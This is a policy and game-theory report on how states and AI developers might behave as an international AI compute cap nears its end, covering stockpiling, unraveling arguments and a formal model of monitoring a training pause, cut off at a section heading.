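# What states and AI developers would do when they expect an AI compute cap to end

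## Compute caps, how they could end, and what actors could prepare

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI model. Computing power is usually measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations, and the cap applies to the total used in a training run, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data. No such cap has ever existed. Researchers have drafted several, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control, and under most of these drafts the cap would eventually end. States and companies that expect it to end may buy chips, train in secret or prepare to race while it is still in force, and a well-known argument in game theory implies that cooperation could fail long before it ends.

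### What a cap counts

Better AI models come from more computing power, better data and better algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide, but computing power isn't, because it comes from physical machines. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that a leading model needs thousands of them, and that few firms make them. An inspector who knows where the chips are can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

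Their paper is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and it gives concrete thresholds. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones alone. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. (The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

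The two kinds of limit work together, because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be a slow way to break the cap. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. By a rough calculation, sixteen of them running at half that speed would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. The upper threshold is also below the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the draft would forbid developers from repeating runs they have already done.

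AI capability can still rise under a fixed limit on operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. If that trend continued under a fixed cap, a run at the limit after five years could match one that needs 243 times as many operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same line of research, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore treats a compute limit as slowing AI development without pausing it. The MIRI draft also restricts research on algorithms. When a cap ends, developers can immediately apply whatever they have learned in the meantime on a larger scale, using a stock of chips that may itself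 have grown.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No compute cap is in force, and Washington and Beijing have not announced one. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. Donald Trump said then that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead over China of at least a year. Finke uses a much smaller figure, about seven months. A government that believes it has the larger lead will see less reason to bargain it away.

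The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Even a detailed version would govern the use of AI in war and would not limit the size of training runs. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such export controls restrict a rival's computing power without its agreement, and the rival owes nothing in return.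 Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own.

Some developers have moved closer to supporting a limit than their government has. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also asked for laws to slow it. According to UA.News in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), such a law could limit the computing power that companies use to extend capabilities, or bar them from training and deploying models beyond a set level of capability without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the capability thresholds.

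OpenAI's proposal is also based on capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times noted in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* that he did not name a starting level or a date. These proposals come from firms, no treaty supports them, and the president has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections may change what Congress attempts, but they have not yet led to a cap, so there is no approaching end to observe.

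### Four ways a cap could end

Ideally, the parties lift the cap because AI has become safe enough to develop further. Their agreement might include a test for this, which Finke calls a relaxation condition. A cap could also end before it achieves its purpose, in which case much depends on who expects it to end and how early.

In a **scheduled expiry**, the agreement sets an end date and nobody expects an extension. Governments, companies, chip suppliers and investors all know the date years ahead, from the day the agreement is signed, and they know that the others know it too. This gives them longer and more evenly shared warning than any other ending.

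**Failed renewal.** Finke describes an agreement with a fixed term that ends with a conference, where the signatories vote on whether to extend it. The date is public, but until the vote each actor has to estimate the continuation probability, meaning the chance that the agreement survives into the next period. A government that has privately decided to vote against renewal knows more than its partners do, while companies have to guess from elections and speeches. The uncertainty can last almost until the term ends. Washington and Moscow, for example, extended New START, their 2010 treaty on nuclear arsenals, only in the last weeks of its first term. Finke warns that developers who feel sure of non-renewal could spend the remaining time preparing, and that the deadline would give interested parties an obvious time to lobby governments. Preparation and lobbying could reinforce each other,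 since a company that has already bought chips in expectation of non-renewal has a reason to lobby for it.

**Withdrawal after notice.** Arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave if it warns the others first. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required six months' notice, New START three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 two years. Finke recommends four months for a compute cap. He bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished.

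The same clause is less reassuring to the remaining parties, because it guarantees them only four months' warning and the departing state may have decided to leave a year earlier. A limit on training alone would not stop that state from building its data centres before giving notice.

**Sudden collapse.** A cap may end without a set date or any notice. A party might break the limit openly, its rivals might discover a secret project, or a new algorithm could make the threshold meaningless. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may have to weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A violator may know months ahead that the cap will collapse, while everyone else learns within days. Other governments can fear a collapse without knowing when it will come, which gives them a reason to stay ready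 for as long as the cap lasts rather than to rush as a deadline approaches.

### Three preparations

Actors could prepare for any of these endings by stockpiling chips, pre-training models in secret, or getting ready for a breakout, which is an advance past the cap before rivals can respond. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Some of this activity would be permitted preparation, which builds capacity for use after the cap ends without breaking its terms. The rest would be secret violation, which is hidden activity that the cap forbids.

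| Preparation | Permitted preparation | Secret violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling chips | Buying chips for allowed uses, such as running existing models, and keeping them at monitored sites | Hiding chips from inspectors; under the MIRI draft, more than 16 H100-equivalents at an unmonitored site |
| Pre-training ahead of the end | Small runs below the limit, with approval where the agreement demands it | A hidden run above the limit |
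| Readiness to break out | Building data centres, securing electricity, collecting data, keeping a trained staff | Disabling the monitoring equipment, or starting the forbidden run early |

Which preparations are permitted depends on the text of the agreement. A cap that limits only the size of training runs permits research on algorithms, possibly the most valuable kind of preparation, but the MIRI draft would prohibit much of that research. The draft's hardware rules are lenient, since they let existing chips keep serving existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that decided to flout the agreement might therefore be able to move quickly. They think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them.

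Anthropic's recent pause is a small example of how a developer can prepare during one, though it is voluntary and the company set its own rules. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic has not broken a promise by continuing this research, but the example shows that a developer can stop large training runs and still do work that improves the next one.

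The example also shows why states and developers need separate treatment. A treaty would bind governments directly, and companies only through the national laws that implement it. A company could therefore order chips, sign electricity contracts and rehearse its next training run while its government complied fully and hoped to renew the treaty. The company might not be thinking about the foreign rival at all. Amodei, quoted by Lotz in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026), writes that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". For firms that close together, a head start of about three months over a domestic competitor could decide who leads once the cap ends, even if Washington and Beijing were on good terms. A foreign government watching those purchases would struggle to tell commercial planning from state policy. A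 government could also cheat while its private companies obeyed the law. Scher and colleagues count covert state-backed projects inside member countries among the main threats to their agreement.

### The unraveling argument

In game theory, a defection is a breach of cooperation, and unraveling is the spread of defection backward from a known last period to earlier ones. The unraveling argument for two parties under a compute cap uses four payoffs. Each party receives C if both comply and R if both race. If one breaks out while the other waits, the first receives T and the second receives S. The argument rests on five premises.

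1. Both parties know when the cap will end, and each knows that the other knows.
2. In the last period, defection pays better whatever the other side does: T is greater than C, and R is greater than S.
3. In every earlier period, the parties comply only because a defection now would cost them the other side's cooperation later.
4. A party can defect and gain from it before its rival is able to detect the breach and respond.
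5. Both parties reason by backward induction, which means solving the game from its last move to its first, and each expects the other to do the same.

If all five premises hold, both parties defect in the last period because no later cooperation remains to lose. Both foresee this one period earlier, when their behaviour can no longer affect whether the other cooperates in the final period, so they defect then as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the cap fails at the start. A milder conclusion, that compliance holds for years and decays only towards the end, requires the premises to be roughly true only near the deadline.

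The premises are not equally secure. The first holds almost perfectly when the cap has a scheduled expiry, partly when its renewal is in doubt, and hardly at all when it collapses suddenly. The second depends on what leaders believe about AI. A leader who thinks an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy its makers and everyone else has no reason to rank T above C, and the political hopes of Scher and colleagues depend on leaders holding that belief. The third is open to doubt because states deal with one another on many subjects, so a reputation for breaking treaties would outlast the cap. Finke, who assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

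Permitted preparation requires much less. An actor only has to expect the cap to end and judge that a head start is worth its cost. It can intend to obey the cap until the final day, and it need not assume anything about how its rivals reason. Its rivals cannot accuse it of a breach. But each data centre it finishes raises what it would gain from a breakout and worsens the position of a party that waited. Lawful preparation can therefore make the second premise true even if it was false when the parties signed.

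## Game theory: why a known last period undermines cooperation, and when it does not

Economists usually make the unraveling argument with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under a compute cap, cooperating means complying and defecting means breaking out. In the examples below, the payoffs are C = 2.5 (both comply), T = 3.2 (breaking out alone), R = 1.0 (both race) and S = 0.6 (waiting alone). They come from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint in AI development, and here each is what a party receives in a single period. The unit is arbitrary and only the differences between payoffs matter. Compared with mutual compliance, a party gets 0.7 more by breaking out alone, and each party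 gets 1.5 less if both race.

### A three-period cap, solved backward

Suppose the cap binds for three periods and both governments know it. Backward induction starts in period 3. If the other side complies, a government gets a payoff of 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by complying. If the other side races, it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by complying. Neither side can retaliate after the last period, so both race and get 1.0.

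Both governments can work this out in period 2. Period 3 will bring each of them 1.0 whatever they do now, so each adds 1.0 to all four payoffs. This does not change which option is best, so both race again. In period 1 they add 2.0 to each payoff and race for the same reason.

| Total from this period to the end | Both comply now | Break out alone now | Both race now | Wait alone now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
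| Period 3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Period 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Period 1 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Each government ends with 3.0 instead of the 7.5 it would have had under full compliance. With thirty periods, the same reasoning would apply, and the shortfall would be 45 instead of 4.5. It is hard to believe that governments would forgo that much, and *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) documents that people in experiments often do cooperate for a while.

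The result also depends on what each side expects of the other. As the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out, constant defection is the best reply in a single round but not against every possible opponent in a repeated game. Against a rival that complies until someone betrays it, a government would do best to comply twice and break out in period 3, for a total of 8.2. Racing at once would bring only 5.2. But a rival that foresees the betrayal in period 3 will break out in period 2, and a government that foresees this will move in period 1. The game theorist Abraham Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that every Nash equilibrium of the finite game has defection in every round. (A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone.)

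### An agreement without a known last period

Now suppose that nobody knows when the cap will end, and let p be the continuation probability. Each party adopts permanent retaliation: it complies until the other breaks out, then races for good. A party that always complies can expect

C + pC + p²C + … = C / (1 − p).

A party that breaks out now gets T once and R in every later period:

T + pR + p²R + … = T + pR / (1 − p).

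Compliance is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − p gives C ≥ T − p(T − R), and therefore

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R) = 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32.

The sums leave out what the parties receive after the cap ends. If they would race then in either case, that amount is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

A threshold of 0.32 is low. A cap that only just meets it will probably end before the next period, and its expected remaining life is less than half a period. Complying is still the better choice, because a breakout gains 0.7 once, while each further period of cooperation is worth 1.5. The threshold is higher for impatient leaders, rising to 0.40 if they value the next period's payoff at 80 per cent of today's.

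The length of a period, which in this model is the time a breakout can go unanswered, matters more. Suppose a cap has a 60 per cent chance of surviving each year. If rivals detect and answer a breakout within a year, the chance that the cap lasts until they respond is 0.6, well above the threshold. If they need three years, the chance falls to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, and breaking out becomes the better choice. Slow detection can therefore undermine an agreement that most observers expect to survive the coming year.

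Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two governments each expect the other to race, both will race at any value of p, because each gets 1.0 by racing too and 0.6 by waiting alone.

Expecting the cap to collapse can therefore cause it to collapse. Suppose outside events, such as an election or a new algorithm, leave the cap a 60 per cent chance of surviving each period. If the parties trust each other, compliance is worth 6.25 and breaking out 4.70. If each party comes to believe that the other has a 50 per cent chance of abandoning the cap each period, the cap's chance of surviving falls to 30 per cent. By the same formulas, compliance is then worth 3.57 and breaking out 3.63, so each party has a reason to end the cap even though neither wanted it to fail. These figures overstate the value of compliance, because they leave out the period in which the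 other party breaks out and the complying party receives only 0.6.

If the cap has a 60 per cent chance of surviving outside events, it collapses once each side thinks the other is about 47 per cent likely to abandon it. If the chance of surviving outside events is 90 per cent, the cap can hold until that suspicion reaches 65 per cent. If it is 40 per cent, a suspicion of 20 per cent is enough to bring the cap down. The same rumour about a rival's chip purchases could therefore be harmless in the early years of a popular treaty but end the treaty once its renewal is in doubt.

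An agreement without an end date can unravel from the start. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) gives an example in which the game has no fixed last round, but the probability that it continues falls gradually towards one half. Two cooperators receive 2 each, two defectors receive nothing, and a lone cooperator loses 3. If a lone defector receives 5, the formula above puts the threshold for cooperation at 0.6. The continuation probability eventually falls below that, and nobody cooperates from then on. By backward induction, nobody cooperates in the earlier rounds either. If a lone defector receives 4, the threshold is 0.5, the probability never falls below it, and cooperation can last.

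By the same reasoning, cooperation under a compute cap would unravel from the beginning if the cap's chance of survival sank towards 10 per cent, even if its text named no end date. Cooperation could last if that chance settled at 40 per cent. Leaving the end date out of a treaty therefore helps only if it changes how likely the parties think the treaty is to survive.

### Cooperation despite a known end

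In several situations, rational players can cooperate for most of a game even when they know which round is last. The best-known explanation is doubt about the other player. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) supposes that one player assigns a small probability to the other being committed to Tit-for-Tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent without that commitment has good reason to play Tit-for-Tat anyway, because a single unprovoked defection would reveal that the opponent isn't committed and end cooperation for good. The doubtful player also has good reason to cooperate, since a Tit-for-Tat opponent would answer any defection by defecting.

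Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. With the payoffs used here, a simple version of their formula implies that, in the equilibria that are best for the players, nobody defects while more than 3 + 4/d rounds remain, where d is the initial probability that a player is committed to Tit-for-Tat. If d is 10 per cent, that is 43 rounds. If each round lasts a year, the guarantee is useless for any plausible treaty. If the parties can detect and answer a breach within a month, a ten-year cap has 120 rounds, and the theorem rules out defection in the first 77. Cooperation may last much longer than that, since the formula is loose. In one of their examples, it allows defection in the last ten rounds when defection should occur only in the last one.

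Doubt about a rival's preferences sustains cooperation less reliably than doubt about its strategy. A government might wonder whether its rival prefers mutual compliance to a successful breakout, perhaps because the rival fears uncontrollable AI. Kreps and colleagues show that a little doubt of this kind can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but only if both sides have it. If everyone knows that one government would break out whenever it could, that government's uncertainty about the other does not help, and both defect throughout. Even with doubt on both sides, equilibria without long-run cooperation remain possible. A leader who boasts that nothing would make his country hold back may therefore be hurting his own interests by removing his rival's doubt.

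Cooperation can also survive a known last period when the single-round game has more than one equilibrium. *Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1985) proves that if the game lasts long enough, it has equilibria whose average payoffs come close to almost any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. The main condition is that each player does better in one equilibrium of the single-round game than in another. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

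Suppose, though, that in period 3 the governments could also join an inspected transition project that is worth 2.0 to each of them, and that neither could gain by quitting on its own to race. The last period would then have two equilibria, the project at 2.0 and the race at 1.0. The governments could agree to join the project if neither had broken out earlier, and to race otherwise. A government that broke out in period 2 would gain 0.7 in that period but lose 1.0 in the next, so both would comply until the project began.

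Money can serve the same purpose. In one of their 1998 examples, Benoît and Krishna let two players pay into a joint account at the start and divide it at the end. The players receive the money only if both name the same division, so they can credibly plan to leave a defector with nothing. Each player stands to lose 4 by defecting in the last period, more than the 3 it could gain. For the compute cap, a deposit worth more than 0.7 to each government would be enough to protect the last period, if someone could be trusted to hold it.

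Roy Radner's explanation, first published in 1980 and repeated in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (2009), is that players may not bother with small gains. If firms accept nearly their best possible profit, a cartel can last for any chosen part of a long but finite industry life. Under a ten-period cap, full compliance is worth 25, and a breakout in the last period raises that to 25.7. A government that ignores differences below 3 per cent would comply to the end.

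Benoît and Krishna report the objection that a gain that is small compared with the whole game can be large compared with what remains. In the last period, a gain of 0.7 is a 28 per cent improvement on 2.5. Radner's result also depends on the number of firms. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every equilibrium is close to full competition, so the argument is more promising for two superpowers than for a crowded market of AI developers. The argument also fits poorly with a technology that some leaders expect to decide the balance of power, since nobody would regard such an advantage as negligible.

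Backward induction over a long game requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge, which means that each player knows the number, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. In *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), Neyman proves that an extremely small departure from common knowledge is enough to make cooperation possible. The players always know the length to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly, but the chain of knowledge about each other's knowledge holds for only a limited number of steps. In a 100-round game with a 5 per cent chance that the players do not know the exact length, it would hold for about five steps.

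*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) studies a version closer to treaty politics. Each partner privately knows when it will leave, and the game ends when the first one leaves. If the dates are independent, a partner that plans to leave after the next period still cooperates now, because the other probably expects to continue and will cooperate once more in return. When cooperating gives the other partner three times what the cooperator gives up, this cooperation holds as long as the other is at least one-third likely to stay beyond the departing partner's last period. If both partners learn both dates, cooperation fails altogether.

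Cooperation is harder to sustain when something like a trade war or a sudden advance in algorithms could give both governments the same reason to leave at the same time. In Salmi's model, with the same three-to-one ratio, simple retaliation no longer sustains cooperation once the chance of a common exit date reaches one half. She shows that cooperation can still last through most of a long game, but only if the players randomise as their own exit approaches, with probabilities that keep the other side just willing to continue. Governments seem unlikely to randomise in this way.

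Her result also matters for withdrawal clauses. A notice period, such as the four months that Finke recommends, makes a private exit date public, and in the model a public date removes the reason to comply during those months. The warning may still be useful, as long as nobody relies on others to keep complying after it is given.

### How well the game fits a compute cap

Neyman's exception is of little use when a cap has a scheduled expiry. It is more useful when renewal is uncertain, because if many people expect an extension, the date in the text does not determine when the cap will stop binding.

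There is more disagreement about whether breaking out pays in the last period. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models competition over AI that could match people at most tasks as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that racing is not always the dominant strategy and that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The four payoffs show how. If a leader values a catastrophe at zero and thinks a breakout has more than a 22 per cent chance of causing one, T falls below C. If the leader values the catastrophe at −10, a chance of about 5 per cent is enough.

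Fear of a catastrophe removes a government's temptation to race while its rival complies, but not its fear of being left behind. If the other side is already racing, waiting may do little to prevent the catastrophe, so racing can still be the better response. The last period then has two equilibria, one in which both comply and one in which both race, and the governments will comply only if each expects the other to. This is a problem of trust, which is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race even if it were sure the other would comply.

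The assumption that compliance rests only on the cap's own future is the weakest of the five, because states keep dealing with each other after a cap ends. Benoît and Krishna treat any repeated game as a finite game followed by an "end-game", and show that cooperation can last if the end-game contains a sufficiently severe threat. Here the threat has to outweigh the final gain of 0.7. If other states can respond to a breakout after a month instead of a year, that gain falls to a twelfth, about 0.06, and a modest trade penalty might outweigh it.

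*Why I Think Pause Is Impossible* lists indefinite continuation among the things a pause would need to work. This condition is stronger than necessary, because players can sustain cooperation in a finite game when something of value depends on how it ends. Indefinite continuation also doesn't guarantee cooperation, which can fail if the game's prospects decline.

Later relations deter cheating only if a rival is willing to carry out the punishment, and breaking off trade would also hurt the country that does it. A government that complies until the cap expires and starts racing the next morning has broken no promise, so its rival has no violation to punish. Companies are in a different position. If national law makes a forbidden training run a crime, a prosecutor can still act after the cap expires, and the company's compliance does not depend on a foreign rival's future cooperation. For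 companies, the unraveling argument applies mainly to the law itself, which may lapse when the treaty does.

The possibility of a decisive breakout makes cooperation harder to sustain. The threat of permanent retaliation deters a breakout only if the victim can still retaliate, and a country that gained overwhelming military or economic power from AI might have nothing to fear. Let w be the chance that a breakout is decisive, meaning that the party that broke out keeps receiving 3.2 in every later period instead of falling to 1.0. The threshold for the continuation probability then rises from 0.32 to 0.32/(1 − w), which is 0.42 at w = 0.25 and 0.64 at w = 0.5. If w is above roughly 0.68, no continuation probability is high enough, and each side would have a reason to break out first even if everyone expected the cap to last forever. These figures include the winner's advantage only for as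 long as the cap would otherwise have lasted, so they probably understate the problem.

How decisive a breakout could be depends partly on how long the violator has before its rival restarts. *Agreements Have a Clock* considers a leader that has stopped while a follower secretly advances. The leader stays ahead if it restarts before the follower catches up. Its delay is the time it needs to detect the violation and restart, or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter. A follower that starts a secret run a month before the pause is due to expire therefore has at most a month before the leader may lawfully resume. This makes a last-minute violation less dangerous than the three-period game suggests, but it does not show that either country would prefer to comply.

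Finally, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same four payoffs in every round, whereas preparation accumulates. Suppose that new data centres raise T by 0.3 each period while p stays at 0.6. In the first period the threshold is 0.32, well below p, so compliance is the better choice. By the seventh period T has reached 5.0 and the threshold is 0.63, which is above p, so breaking out is better. If both governments can foresee this and expect a race from then on, the cap has a known last period even though its text does not specify one. Preparation by the party that does not break out first could offset some of the increase in T, because spare capacity lets that party respond sooner.

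Standard theorems on cooperation in games with changing conditions give little reason to expect cooperation to last under a compute cap. As Salmi explains, an important assumption behind them is that play eventually returns to a particular earlier state. That may be impossible after a decisive breakout, and engineers will not forget what they learned under the cap.

The game also has only two moves, complying and breaking out, and permitted preparation counts as complying. Such preparation never triggers permanent retaliation, so even a continuation probability far above 0.32 does not discourage it. The parties could agree to treat excessive preparation as a breach, but their inspectors would then have to distinguish a data centre that runs existing models from an identical one whose owner is waiting for the cap to end.

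## Formal models: how the incentive to break out changes over the life of a cap

Both sides would keep acquiring chips during a cap while their best models stayed the same, so a secret training run begun in the third year would go much faster than one begun in the first. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, is the source of the four payoffs used so far and models a 36-month pause between two countries. Gan finds that the pause gets harder to sustain as the months pass, but that a violation in the last few months would start too late to overtake the leader. He takes the growth of computing power as given, so his model does not show how much countries would invest if they expected to renegotiate. The most useful models of that decision come from research on climate treaties.

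### A constant gap and a shrinking window

In Gan's example, one country leads in AI and another is six months behind. The pause begins when the leader has a model that can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. During the pause, both countries stop all work that would make their models more capable. This is stricter than a compute cap, which would let some of that work continue below the limit. Both countries still run existing models and do safety research, and their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles once a year.

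Suppose the follower secretly resumes development. It makes progress through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. In his calculation, diffusion closes about 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast at first and slow once there is little left to learn. That is why the follower needs 12 months, and not six, to draw level with a leader that has stopped. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the catch-up time would be

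ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. For a follower that has kept pace six months behind, a catch-up time of 12 months implies that u is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan takes the lag and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and infers the strength of diffusion from them.

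The gap stays the same for as long as both countries comply. But a follower that starts cheating in month 12 has twice the research capacity it had at the beginning, and it catches up in 8.61 months. One that starts in month 24 has four times the capacity and needs only 5.74 months. By then the leader's time to react has more than halved, but a comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change. A rule requiring inspectors to find any violation within ten months would be good enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

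### Where the four payoffs come from

In Gan's game, a payoff is the value of a final outcome, whereas the previous section treated it as what a party receives in one period. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control (power over what happens once advanced AI exists) at 4. A catastrophe leaves both countries with neither. If both comply or both race, each can expect half of the control. The probability of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither races, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2.

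- C, both comply: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T, one breaks out unanswered: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R, both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S, one waits while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

These results depend mostly on the value of control. With the other numbers unchanged, T is greater than C only if control is worth more than twice as much as survival. Below that, neither country would want to break out while the other complied. But the credibility of a country's threat to restart after discovering a violation also depends on the value of control. Restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, but waiting would be the better choice if control were worth less than about 2.7. So a government that values control highly is tempted to cheat, but its threat to restart if the other country cheats is also credible.

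### Monitoring that deters and that both sides will pay for

The game covers one review date. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays its share in advance and then decides whether to comply or to advance in secret. If inspectors discover a violation within the response window, the other country restarts and both get R; otherwise, the cheater gets T.

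Let m be the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a violation was under way, and let w be the response window in months. The chance that the violation stays hidden for the whole window is e^(−mw). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w = ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w.

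There is also an upper limit on m. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and a country joins only if the remaining payoff, C − 27m, is at least the 1.0 it would get from a race. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383 / w is at most 0.0556, which requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. His main example assumes that the leader can restart at once, so the response window for a violation by the follower equals the follower's catch-up time.

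| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the agreement fails because the monitoring needed to deter violations would leave the countries worse off than a race. In month 24, for example, inspectors could still deter a violation, but the countries would be left with a payoff of 0.70, compared with 1.0 in a race.

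This example involves very little monitoring. At the start of the pause, inspectors would need about 31 months on average to find a violation and would have a 32 per cent chance of finding it within the 12-month window. That is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it escapes detection and loses 1.5 if inspectors find the violation in time. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Gan's model assumes that governments care only about average payoffs, whereas a real government might refuse to stop its AI programme at those odds. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10 per cent would take a detection rate of about 0.19 per month. Under Gan's assumptions, that much monitoring would lower each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even when the burden of monitoring is low enough, both countries will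 still race if each expects the other to.

### What moves the date

Gan recalculates the last supportable month under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
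| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Full-speed development would take 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Diffusion supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress instead of 81 | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

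Of these, the growth of computing power bears most directly on what countries do when they expect a cap to end. Gan fixes the growth rate in advance, but a government that expects the pause to end has a reason to buy chips faster. In his model, buying chips as insurance against an early collapse would help to cause one, even if every chip were legal and sat in a monitored data centre.

Safety research has the opposite effect if both countries commit to the same programme and inspectors can verify it, because it makes compliance less dangerous. Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe under mutual compliance from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and preserving the agreement is worth more, so a response window of 5.44 months is enough.

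A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, because it relies on its own research, which does not slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months, and an agreement between the two could at least begin.

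A leader could also try to lengthen the window by slowing the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as chip controls might, adds 1.3 months to the catch-up time. Halving diffusion, which would mean keeping the leader's methods secret, adds 2.9 months.

### A violation close to the scheduled end

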